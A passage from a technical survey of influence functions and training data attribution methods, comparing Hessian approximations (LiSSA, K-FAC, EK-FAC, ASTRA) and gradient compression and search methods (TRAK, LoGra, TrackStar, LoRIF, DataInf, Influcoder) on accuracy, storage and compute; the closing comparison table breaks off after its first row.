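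Large networks have a much wider spread of curvatures than 1.9 and 0.1, so LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and it has to start again for every query. The step size is also hard to choose. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, searched over powers of ten and found that the best value was 1 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The quality of the scores depended heavily on this choice, which may be why LiSSA has done badly in some published comparisons, occasionally worse than a dot product of gradients with no Hessian.

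### The Gauss-Newton Hessian and damping

Negative curvature also makes LiSSA diverge. If $\sigma$ is negative, $1-\alpha\sigma$ is greater than 1 and the error grows with every term. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with a matrix that cannot have negative eigenvalues.

The chain rule splits the Hessian of one example's loss into two parts. Let $\hat y$ be the network's outputs, $\mathbf J$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $H_{\hat y}$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then

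$$\nabla^2L=\mathbf J^\top H_{\hat y}\,\mathbf J+\sum_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat y_k}\,\nabla^2\hat y_k$$

The first part comes from the curvature of the loss, and the second from the curvature of the network. The Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ is the average of the first part over the training set. It treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters near their trained values. For a loss that is convex in the outputs, such as the squared error or the negative log-probability, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues.

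For example, a network with two weights, both currently 1, outputs $w_1w_2$. The target is 4 and the loss is half the squared error. The full Hessian has eigenvalues 3 and −1, and the eigenvalue −1 corresponds to the direction in which both weights grow equally. The Gauss-Newton Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction in which one weight grows and the other shrinks by the same amount, which leaves the output unchanged to first order.

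The Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ still needs damping because it can have zero eigenvalues, as in the example. Large networks have many parameter directions that barely affect the outputs, so inverting $G$ would mean dividing by zero or a number very close to it. Adding $\lambda$ to the diagonal raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$, so damping of 0.1 changes the example's eigenvalues from 2 and 0 to 2.1 and 0.1.

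The substitution discards the second part of the formula, which can be large early in training. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Hessians Matter* that this part vanishes if the network fits every example almost perfectly, because the factor $\partial L/\partial\hat y_k$ is then close to zero.

Stopping LiSSA early also acts as damping. Wang and colleagues show that cutting the series off after $T$ terms is roughly the same as adding $1/(\alpha T)$ to $\lambda$. In the two-pixel example, stopping after ten terms adds about 0.2, which is small next to the eigenvalue of 1.9 but twice the eigenvalue of 0.1. When $\lambda$ is small and the iterations are few, the effective damping is therefore much larger than the reported $\lambda$.

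### Keeping only the leading eigenvectors

If one knew the eigenvectors $u_k$ of the Hessian and their eigenvalues $\sigma_k$, no solver would be necessary, because inversion would just mean dividing by the eigenvalues:

$$\mathcal I(z,q)=\sum_k\frac{\big(u_k^\top\nabla L(q,\theta)\big)\big(u_k^\top\nabla L(z,\theta)\big)}{\sigma_k}$$

In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa and colleagues (2021) compute only a few terms of this sum, using a classical algorithm called Arnoldi iteration. It starts from one vector $b$ and computes $Hb$, $H^2b$ and so on by repeated Hessian-vector products. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the directions with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, so those directions gradually dominate. After each multiplication, the algorithm removes the overlap with the earlier vectors. This produces a small matrix that describes how $H$ acts on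 the space these vectors span, and its eigenvectors give approximations to the leading eigenvectors of $H$.

According to *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), Schioppa and colleagues ran the iteration for a space of 200 dimensions and kept around 50 directions. Every gradient then shrinks to a list of about 50 numbers, and the slow part runs once per model instead of once per query. In one experiment, which scored each training example's influence on its own loss, the setup took 353 seconds, and LiSSA was about 10,000 times slower. This task is the worst case for LiSSA because every example needs its own inverse-Hessian-vector product. The method worked on vision transformers with 300 million parameters, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to until 2023.

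The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) objects that the method keeps the directions that the inverse Hessian weights least, because the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian correspond to the smallest eigenvalues of its inverse. In the two-pixel example, keeping only the leading eigenvector gives a score of +0.38 instead of −2.82. Schioppa and colleagues found mislabelled examples better with Arnoldi iteration than with random projection of the gradients on one network, but slightly worse on another. They repeated the second test with Hessian-vector products over the full data set and got almost the same result, so noise in the eigenvectors did not cause the worse performance.

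Wang and colleagues tested how much the other directions matter on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They projected the inverse-Hessian-vector product onto the eigenvectors with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-5}$, and measured the linear datamodeling score at each threshold. Keeping only high-curvature directions lowered the score substantially. When they ran LiSSA, the score also kept rising long after the high-curvature directions had converged.

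### K-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) keeps all the directions but assumes the curvature has a simple structure. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. It starts from the form of the gradient in a single layer.

A linear layer multiplies its input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $s=Wa$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the output $s_i$, and does so in proportion to the input $a_j$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$ is therefore $g_i\,a_j$, where $g_i$ is the derivative with respect to $s_i$. For the whole layer, this is an outer product:

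$$\nabla_WL=g\,a^\top$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but only 2,000 numbers determine its gradient on one example. These are the inputs $a$ and the derivatives $g$ of the loss with respect to the outputs, taken before the activation function. Stacked into one column, the gradient is the Kronecker product $a\otimes g$, which multiplies the vector $g$ by each entry of $a$ in turn and joins the results end to end.

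The next step connects gradients to curvature. For a network with a softmax output and the negative log-probability as its loss, the Gauss-Newton Hessian equals the average of each gradient times its own transpose, provided that one draws the labels from the model's own predicted probabilities. Using the actual training labels gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which tracks the curvature less well. For one layer this gives

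$$G_\ell=\mathbb E\big[(a\otimes g)(a\otimes g)^\top\big]=\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big]$$

K-FAC now makes two approximations. It ignores curvature that links different layers, so that each layer has its own separate block. Within a layer it treats $a$ and $g$ as independent, which turns the average of a product into a product of averages:

$$G_\ell\approx\mathbb E[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb E[gg^\top]=A\otimes S$$

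The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. If $V$ is the part of the query's gradient that belongs to this layer, arranged in the same shape as $W$, the inverse-Hessian-vector product without damping is simply

$$S^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}$$

For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block $G_\ell$ has $10^{12}$ entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it takes on the order of $10^{18}$ operations. The two factors together have two million entries, or eight megabytes, and inverting them takes about $2\times10^9$ operations. The inverses can be reused for every query, which then takes two matrix multiplications per layer.

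### The eigenvalue correction

The independence assumption is often wrong. Suppose a layer has a single input and a single output. On half of the examples, both $a$ and $g$ are 2, and on the other half both are 0. The true curvature is the average of $a^2g^2$, which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $g^2$ and gets $2\times2=4$. If instead $a$ is 2 and $g$ is 0 on half of the examples, and $a$ is 0 and $g$ is 2 on the other half, the true curvature is 0, but K-FAC still gives 4.

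EK-FAC, which George and colleagues proposed in 2018, corrects this by measuring the eigenvalues directly. The eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$ are the Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, so finding them takes little computation. EK-FAC keeps these directions but replaces each one's eigenvalue with the average squared gradient along it, again with labels drawn from the model's predictions. In the one-weight layer this gives exactly 8 and 0. In larger layers the directions may also be wrong, and EK-FAC does not correct them.

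Damping is straightforward in this form. One rotates the query's gradient into the eigenvector basis, divides each entry by its eigenvalue plus $\lambda$, and rotates back. This form also requires another pass over the data and more memory. A square layer needs extra storage for three matrices the size of its weight matrix, while a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs needs extra storage of 5.25 times the size of its weight matrix.

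### EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions. They applied it to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (Grosse et al., 2023) calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's representation separately, and treated the attention layers and the rest of the model as fixed. The MLP layers hold most of the parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. The restriction probably misses some influence that passes through attention. The damping for each layer was a tenth of the mean eigenvalue. For the largest models, a further approximation divided each layer's curvature into smaller blocks to save memory.

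When a network processes text, each layer applies the same weights to every token in a sequence, so the gradient for a 512-token sequence is a sum of 512 outer products instead of one. The curvature would be 512 times that of a single token if the tokens' gradients were independent with mean zero, and $512^2$ times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues estimated $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, but measured the eigenvalues using gradients summed over the whole sequence. The eigenvalue correction therefore captures at least part of the dependence between tokens.

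Searching the training data became the bottleneck once approximating the inverse Hessian took little compute. Scoring a sequence requires its gradient, and computing gradients for the entire training corpus takes as much compute as training the model. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation.

The first approach was to filter the corpus with a variant of BM25 and score only the 10,000 sequences that best matched the query's words. This filtering takes little compute, but it discards any influential sequence that shares few words with the query.

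The other was query batching, which computes each training sequence's gradient once and uses it for many queries before discarding it. This is possible because the gradient does not depend on the query, but it requires keeping all the $s_q$ in memory, and each is as large as the MLP layers. Grosse and colleagues therefore approximated each layer's part of $s_q$ by a matrix of rank 32, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, this takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million. On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores from the compressed vectors were almost the same as scores from the full ones. Hundreds of queries could then share one scan, and for most of their experiments they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences.

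Sindlinger and colleagues found less agreement when they compared query batching with two ways of applying K-FAC to randomly projected gradients, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.75. They checked only 16 pairs of queries per grammatical phenomenon, and because both approaches involve compression, the comparison cannot show which of them distorts the scores. Query batching came within six percentage points of the best alternative at retrieving relevant sentences.

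Retraining to check the estimates was infeasible at this scale. Grosse and colleagues instead compared their estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the parameters reached by changing one example's weight while staying close to the trained model's predictions and parameters. They used networks small enough to compute the PBRF accurately, which were MLPs for tabular data, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. For each, they correlated the estimated effects of 500 random training examples with the PBRF, averaging over ten measurements. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA on every task, and both were more accurate than a dot product of gradients, which ignores the Hessian.

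They repeated the comparison for five queries on the 810-million-parameter model, approximating the PBRF with many training steps, and the methods ranked in the same order. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries, even counting the time to fit the factors. The sequences it ranked highest clearly overlapped with the query, while those from the plain dot product had no noticeable connection to it.

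These checks support using EK-FAC in place of LiSSA, but they do not cover the three larger models. Agreement with the PBRF is also a weaker result than agreement with retraining.

### Does better curvature give better attribution?

A more accurate inverse does not necessarily give better scores, because influence functions rest on assumptions that neural networks violate. Hong and colleagues tested whether it does on networks small enough for the full Hessian. They trained MLPs on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and measured linear datamodeling scores with about 5,000 retrainings per setting.

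The full Hessian consistently gave the best attribution, followed closely by the Gauss-Newton Hessian, then the Gauss-Newton Hessian with a separate block per layer, EK-FAC and finally K-FAC. The gaps were larger in deeper networks and narrowed towards the end of training.

The approximation that adds the most numerical error is not always the one that does the most harm to attribution. The table divides the total error between the full Hessian and K-FAC into steps, and does the same for the total drop in LDS, for a network with eight layers:

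| Approximation step | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS drop, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS drop, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Separate block per layer | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

After 10 epochs, switching to the Gauss-Newton Hessian causes very little of the error but most of the loss in attribution quality. After 1,000 epochs its effect is small, as expected for a network that fits its training data well. Dropping the eigenvalue correction does considerable harm at both stages. Hong and colleagues caution that the order of these effects may differ in larger models, and did not test transformers. They also used a cut-off for small eigenvalues instead of damping, without checking how much the results depend on it.

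Wang and colleagues developed a method, ASTRA, that approximates the inverse more accurately in larger networks. It runs the same series as LiSSA but multiplies each step by the inverse of the EK-FAC matrix. This evens out the curvature, so that all directions converge at similar speeds. Suppose that in the two-pixel example an approximation had estimated the eigenvalues as 1.5 and 0.2 instead of 1.9 and 0.1. Using that approximation alone would give a score of −1.12. Using its inverse to correct each step of the series, with a suitable step size, gives −2.79 after ten steps, compared with −0.91 for ten terms of the ordinary series.

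In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, with the same step size on all four data sets for which they plotted its progress. It improved on EK-FAC in almost every setting, including GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. The largest gain was for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the LDS rose from 0.25 to 0.6 when they averaged the scores of several trained models. EK-FAC needs additional assumptions for convolutional layers, which probably explains its poor result there. Averaging over models helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors in approximating the inverse Hessian limit the scores in some settings, while dependence on one particular training run limits them in others.

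The evidence on the eigenvalue correction is less consistent. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that EK-FAC beat K-FAC in every configuration tested on image generators. Sindlinger and colleagues found almost no difference in language models. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical phenomenon, and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained it. The share averaged 56.1 percent for EK-FAC and 55.9 percent for K-FAC across four phenomena. They scaled all gradients to the same length, so this result may not carry over to ordinary influence scores.

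Using some form of curvature still helped. With the open-source library *Bergson* (2026), they also tested gradient similarity without curvature and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the projected gradients themselves. K-FAC was best on all four grammatical phenomena and TrackStar was best on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports the opposite for images. The cosine between gradients, with no Hessian, picked out more coherent training images than influence functions did, judging by the top ten images for a test image. But the cosine also ignores the length of the gradients, which keeps unusual examples with a high loss from dominating. The improvement may come from ignoring length rather than from leaving out the Hessian.

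Curvature may not be the main obstacle to tracing facts in language models to their training documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, EK-FAC recovered 70 percent of the true sources, and TRAK, which uses randomly projected gradients, recovered about 90 percent. With fifty documents per fact, EK-FAC fell to 45 percent and TRAK to below 10 percent.

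Yu and colleagues then changed the loss rather than the curvature. The gradient of the usual loss on a token shrinks in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that token, so once the model has learned a fact, the words that state it contribute almost nothing to the score. They used the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient points in the same direction without this factor, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with fifty documents per fact and distracting documents that imitated the queries, these two changes raised the recall of a plain dot product of gradients, which uses no Hessian, from 1 percent to 100 percent.

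## Compressing and storing gradients to search a whole training set

After computing a query's inverse-Hessian-vector product, one must still compare it with the gradient of every training example. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) report in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that computing all those gradients once for a large language model often costs over a million dollars. They timed EK-FAC on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a billion tokens of web text. Scoring 256 queries would have taken 11,300 hours on an A100 data-centre graphics processor, because EK-FAC recomputes the training gradients for every batch of queries.

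The alternative is to compute each gradient once and store it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* for an eight-billion-parameter model and its entire training set, 365 million passages from the web corpus C4. Each gradient has eight billion entries and takes 32 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, so storing all 365 million would take nearly 12 million terabytes. Chang and colleagues shrank each gradient about 120,000-fold, to 65,536 numbers, or 262 kilobytes. The whole index came to 87 terabytes, still a few hundred times larger than the text, which takes about 0.3 terabytes at two bytes per token.

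### Random projection

Most of these methods compress gradients by random projection. They multiply every gradient by the same random $k \times p$ matrix $P$, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $k$ is much smaller. Each of the $k$ resulting numbers is the dot product of the gradient with a random direction.

The two-pixel vectors from the earlier sections, $(1,\,0.2)$ and $(0.2,\,1)$, show why this roughly preserves dot products. Their dot product is 0.4. We can project both onto a single direction whose two entries are each +1 or −1 at random. If the signs agree, the projections are both 1.2 or both −1.2, so their product is 1.44. If the signs differ, the projections are 0.8 and −0.8 in some order, so their product is −0.64. The two cases are equally likely, so the average product is exactly 0.4. One direction gives a very poor estimate, but the average over many independent directions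 is close to the true value.

In general, if the entries of $P$ are independent with mean zero and variance $1/k$, the average of $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix, so

$$\mathbb E\big[(Pg)^\top(Pg')\big]=g^\top g'$$

If the projection matrix has normally distributed entries, the typical error in the dot product of two nearly perpendicular gradients is $\|g\|\,\|g'\|/\sqrt k$. For $k=65{,}536$ this is 0.4 percent of the product of their lengths, however many parameters the model has. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma shows that $k$ need only grow in proportion to $\log n/\epsilon^2$ to keep the error for every pair among $n$ vectors below a fraction $\epsilon$ of the product of their lengths. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) notes that in practice it may be enough for most errors to be small. In its tests on an image classifier and BERT, the errors in cosine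 similarity fell off roughly exponentially.

Small errors can still matter in a very large corpus. Among 365 million unrelated passages, the largest chance error would be about six times the typical one, or a cosine of about 0.024. A relevant passage with a true cosine of 0.01 could rank below a great many irrelevant ones.

The lemma also covers only dot products, whereas an influence score includes the inverse Hessian. Projection methods compute the curvature in the compressed space as well:

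$$\mathcal I_P(z,q)=(Pg_q)^\top(PHP^\top)^{-1}(Pg_z)$$

This requires inverting only a $k\times k$ matrix, but the resulting score is no longer correct on average. In the two-pixel example, the score is +0.38 when the signs agree and −3.2 when they differ, so it averages −1.41, while the true score is −2.82. Choe and colleagues argue that projection acts much like damping, since both limit how many directions contribute to the score. Damping shrinks the contribution of low-curvature directions gradually, while projection removes some directions altogether.

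### TRAK

TRAK, from Park and colleagues, approximates a neural network as a logistic regression, for which good attribution formulas already exist. It uses the log-odds of the correct answer, $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that answer. The usual loss, $-\log p$, equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is the loss of logistic regression. TRAK then treats $f$ as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values, so the network behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients $\nabla f$ instead of pixels or words.

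These inputs have as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK projects each one to a short vector $\phi$. With the vectors for all training examples as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, the score is

$$\tau(z_i,q)=\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\;(1-p_i)$$

The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian. The reweighting factor $1-p_i$ is the training-loss factor from the logistic regression formula. The full formula also divides by one minus the leverage and weights the rows of $\Phi$, but Park and colleagues found that neither step made much difference.

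To reduce the effect of random seeds, TRAK trains several models on random subsets of the data and averages the $1-p_i$ factors and the rest of the formula separately before multiplying them. It then moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets those closest to zero to exactly zero, since most training examples barely affect any one query. Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels, which fit the scores directly to the results of thousands of retrained models. On CIFAR-10 and QNLI, TRAK was about as accurate with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

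TRAK is harder to apply to large language models. A text has a different $p$ for every token, but TRAK uses a single factor based on the average. When Chang and colleagues searched for sentences stating a given fact, using one factor per text instead of one per token reduced the mean reciprocal rank from 0.122 to 0.001. The projection matrix would also take up 128 terabytes for eight billion parameters and about 4,000 dimensions, and Choe and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried TRAK on models with over a billion parameters.

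### LoGra

LoGra, the method Choe and colleagues developed, avoids both the large projection matrix and the full gradient. Like K-FAC, it uses the outer-product form of a linear layer's gradient, $\sum_t g_ta_t^\top$, with one term per token. LoGra projects the layer's inputs $a_t$ and output derivatives $g_t$ separately and then multiplies them:

$$\sum_t (P_{\text{out}}\,g_t)(P_{\text{in}}\,a_t)^\top$$

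For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, reducing the gradient to 4,096 numbers with an ordinary projection would take a matrix of about 4 billion entries. LoGra produces the same number of values, as a 64 by 64 matrix, using two matrices of 64,000 entries each. Chang and colleagues point out that this method is equivalent to a two-sided projection described in 2020.

On the Llama 3 model, LoGra processed 4,696 tokens per second, so indexing the billion tokens would take about 59 hours on one A100. The index took up 3.5 terabytes. Scoring 256 queries would then take under two hours, compared with 11,300 hours for EK-FAC. The paper's headline speed-up of 6,500 times comes from this comparison, but LoGra scored queries in batches of 256 and EK-FAC in batches of four. When both used batches of four, LoGra was about 131 times faster. LoGra's larger batches are still an advantage, since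 EK-FAC already needed 75 gigabytes of memory for four queries. However, Grosse and colleagues' low-rank query vectors would let more queries share each training gradient.

In retraining tests on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and WikiText, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than gradient dot products. Choe and colleagues also tried projecting onto the directions with the highest curvature, as estimated by K-FAC, instead of random ones. This worked better for the two image classifiers but worse for GPT-2. The improvement on the image classifiers does not contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that low-curvature directions also matter, because the high-curvature ones may be the best choice when only a few can be kept, even if keeping more would be better.

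### TrackStar

TrackStar, the method behind the 87-terabyte index, processes each gradient in four steps:

1. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the optimiser already tracks during training. This is a simple diagonal curvature correction, and doing it before projection keeps a few parameters with huge gradients from swamping the rest.
2. Project the gradient with a two-sided projection. For the eight-billion-parameter model, this gives 16 blocks of 4,096 numbers.
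3. Multiply each block by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is a matrix of average products between the entries of the projected gradients. Both the query and the training example go through this step, so their dot product contains the full inverse, $R^{-1}$.
4. Divide the result by its length.

The score is the dot product of the two processed gradients, and therefore their cosine.

Chang and colleagues also adapted $R$ to the task. Their queries shared templates such as "is located in the following country", and passages that merely resembled the template tended to rank highly. To counter this, Chang and colleagues mixed the queries' gradients into $R$, which reduces the weight of the roughly 1,000 directions that the queries have most in common. This requires a set of similar queries, so TrackStar uses the ordinary $R$ when there is none.

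For the largest model, accuracy was still rising at 65,536 dimensions, the most that fit in memory. The method found influential passages in the full corpus, but BM25 remained better at finding passages that state the fact.

### Why examples with large gradients dominate

A raw influence score grows in proportion to the magnitude of the training example's gradient. Long texts have large gradients because each gradient is a sum over tokens. Garbled or mislabelled examples with a high loss also have large gradients. Both kinds of example can reach the top of the list for many unrelated queries. Choe and colleagues found that ordinary influence scores often ranked such outliers highest.

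They used a correction called ℓ-RelatIF, which looks for the example that changes the query's loss most for a given change in the model's losses overall. It divides the score by the square root of the example's influence on its own loss:

$$\frac{g_q^\top H^{-1}g_z}{\sqrt{g_z^\top H^{-1}g_z}}$$

If we write $h=H^{-1/2}g$ for a gradient after curvature correction, the ℓ-RelatIF score is $h_q^\top h_z$ divided by the length of $h_z$. This equals the cosine between the corrected gradients times the length of $h_q$. The length of $h_q$ is the same for every training example, so TrackStar's final step, which scores examples by the cosine, gives the same ranking as ℓ-RelatIF, up to differences in how the two estimate curvature. On the full C4 corpus, normalising the gradients raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.003 to 0.252, before Chang and colleagues added $R$.

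Normalisation has a bias of its own, which favours very short texts. Suppose every token contributes a gradient of length 1, one token's gradient points in the same direction as the query's, and the others are perpendicular to it and to each other. The raw dot product is then proportional to the number of relevant tokens, while the cosine also depends on how much else the text contains:

| Text | Relevant tokens | Raw dot product | Cosine |
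|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 400 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 400 tokens | 5 | 5 | 0.24 |

The four-token text ranks first, even though the longer text with five relevant tokens pushes the model five times as hard. Some of TrackStar's results fit this pattern, though a few examples cannot show how common it is. For a query about an Ethiopian man named Alemayehu who died in Addis Ababa, the second-ranked passage was a brief thank-you comment on a song whose title contained both names. Normalisation also does not remove long, repetitive texts, because repeated tokens push in the same direction and do not dilute each other. For example, one high-ranking page repeated a notice that an entry was available only in English.

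### LoRIF

LoGra spends most of its query time reading gradients from disk (96 percent in one test reported in *LoRIF*). LoRIF therefore compresses the gradients further by approximating each layer's projected gradient matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a GPT-2 layer with a 192 by 768 projected gradient, this can reduce 147,456 numbers to 960.

Inverting the curvature matrix for that layer would also be difficult, since the matrix alone takes more than 80 gigabytes. LoRIF finds only the $r$ leading directions $v_j$ of the projected gradients, with strengths $s_j$, and computes

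$$\mathcal I(z,q)\approx\frac1\lambda\Big[g_q^\top g_z-\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda}\,(v_j^\top g_q)(v_j^\top g_z)\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the damping. Unlike Arnoldi iteration, this does not discard the remaining directions. It treats their curvature as zero, so they keep their full weight of $1/\lambda$.

The following results are for GPT-2 small with 232,585 training sequences and 487 queries. A GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte.

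| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2 GiB (curvature only) | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra, large | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 s |
| LoRIF, small | 0.139 | 4 GiB | 3 s |
| LoGra, small | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| Dot product of projected gradients | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |

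The small version of LoRIF is about as accurate as the small version of LoGra and uses about a ninth of the storage, but both are much less accurate than EK-FAC. Most of the lost accuracy comes from compressing the gradients. When LoRIF stored its largest projected gradients without the second compression, its score rose to 0.388, close to EK-FAC's, but the store grew to 2,298 GiB. The large version of LoRIF in the table also took six hours to set up, compared with 37 minutes for LoGra.

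TrackStar's lower score may be partly due to normalisation. All the sequences had 512 tokens, so normalising had no length differences to correct, and it discarded real differences in how strongly each sequence affected the model.

Retraining was impractical for larger models, so the paper used the tail-patch score, which measures how much the probability of the query's output rises after one more training step on the top-ranked examples. On the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, LoRIF scored 0.99 percent with 647 GiB of storage, while LoGra scored 0.55 percent with 1,639 GiB. Indexing 3.8 million fine-tuning examples with LoRIF for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus took around 190 hours on two GPUs. These tests did not cover the models' much larger pretraining data.

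### DataInf

Fine-tuning offers another way to keep gradients small. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a pair of thin matrices added to each chosen layer, so only these small matrices need gradients. For this setting, Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, replaced the inverse of an average with an average of inverses:

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\;\frac1n\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

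Each inverse on the right has a simple formula, which gives, for each layer,

$$\mathcal I(z,q)\approx\frac1\lambda\Big[g_q^\top g_z-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{(g_q^\top g_i)(g_i^\top g_z)}{\lambda+\|g_i\|^2}\Big]$$

This approximation uses only dot products, so DataInf needs neither a large matrix nor an iterative solver. But its two sides can differ considerably. With a single parameter, $\lambda=1$ and two examples with gradients 1 and 3, the left side is 0.17 and the right side is 0.30. In larger layers, each example corrects only its own direction, with a weight of $1/n$. Unless many examples share a direction, the result stays close to a plain dot product. Kwon and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the square of the number of parameters in the layer, which is why they recommend the method for LoRA.

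On the language model RoBERTa-large, DataInf computed 4,500 influence values in 13 seconds, while LiSSA took 70 seconds and the exact formula took 11,279. On one data set, DataInf's values had a correlation of 0.64 with those from the exact formula, compared with 0.50 for a plain dot product, but these correlations don't measure agreement with the results of retraining.

An independent test was less favourable to DataInf. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) ranked 10,000 chat examples, including 66 toxic ones, by their influence on a set of toxic reference examples. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.007. DataInf scored 0.152, BM25 0.292 and plain gradient similarity 0.631. DataInf may have scored lower because it does not correct for gradient length. In a fact-tracing test, it came close to gradient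 similarity but did not beat it.

### Searching without stored gradients

The influence formula is symmetric: swapping the query and the training example gives the same score. One can therefore train the model slightly on the query and see how the loss on each training example changes. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, take ten steps that lower the query's loss and, starting again from the original model, ten that raise it. They divide each step by a diagonal estimate of the curvature, $F$. For small steps of total size $\eta$, the two resulting models differ in their loss on a training example by

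$$L(z,\theta_+)-L(z,\theta_-)\approx 2\eta\;\nabla L(q,\theta)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

This is an ordinary influence score with a diagonal Hessian, but it requires no training gradients. Berdoz and colleagues rank examples by the absolute difference, which mixes helpful examples with harmful ones.

The method needs no index, but every query requires running two models over the whole training set. Running a model forward takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so each query takes about two thirds of the computation of a training epoch. Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small GPT-2-type models trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia or 2 million tokens of literature. On Wikipedia, one training step on the top ten examples changed the query's likelihood by 78 percent, compared with 57 percent for BM25 and 9 percent for both TrackStar and random examples.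 TrackStar's result is surprisingly poor given how well it did on larger models. In a retraining test on the literary model, removing the method's top examples raised the query's loss more than removing any other method's top examples, but this test covered only four queries.

Another approach trains a small encoder, a network that turns each text into a short list of numbers, so that similar lists indicate high influence. AirRep learns from the measured losses of thousands of small training runs. Kachler and colleagues' Influcoder learns from the cosines between LoRA gradients on a sample of the data. Its training objective rewards matching the overall pattern of these cosines and gives extra weight to the highest ones.

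Influcoder scored examples 35 times faster than LoGra did on the four-billion-parameter model that Influcoder was trained to imitate. Its smallest encoder produces 512 numbers per text, so an index of all 365 million C4 passages would take about 0.75 terabytes. In the toxicity test, Influcoder scored 0.646 and took about six minutes, including set-up. LESS, which computes LoRA gradient cosines directly, scored 0.659 and took 80 minutes. The encoder reproduces any errors in the scores it imitates, which leave out the inverse Hessian. Its accuracy also drops sharply on kinds of text it has not seen in training.

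The table below compares where each method's computation takes place. Representer values also need little storage because they use each example's last-layer features instead of its full gradient.

| Method | Once | For each training example | For each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Fit the curvature factors | Store nothing | Compute one inverse-Hessian-vector product and recompute all training gradients, which a batch of queries can share |
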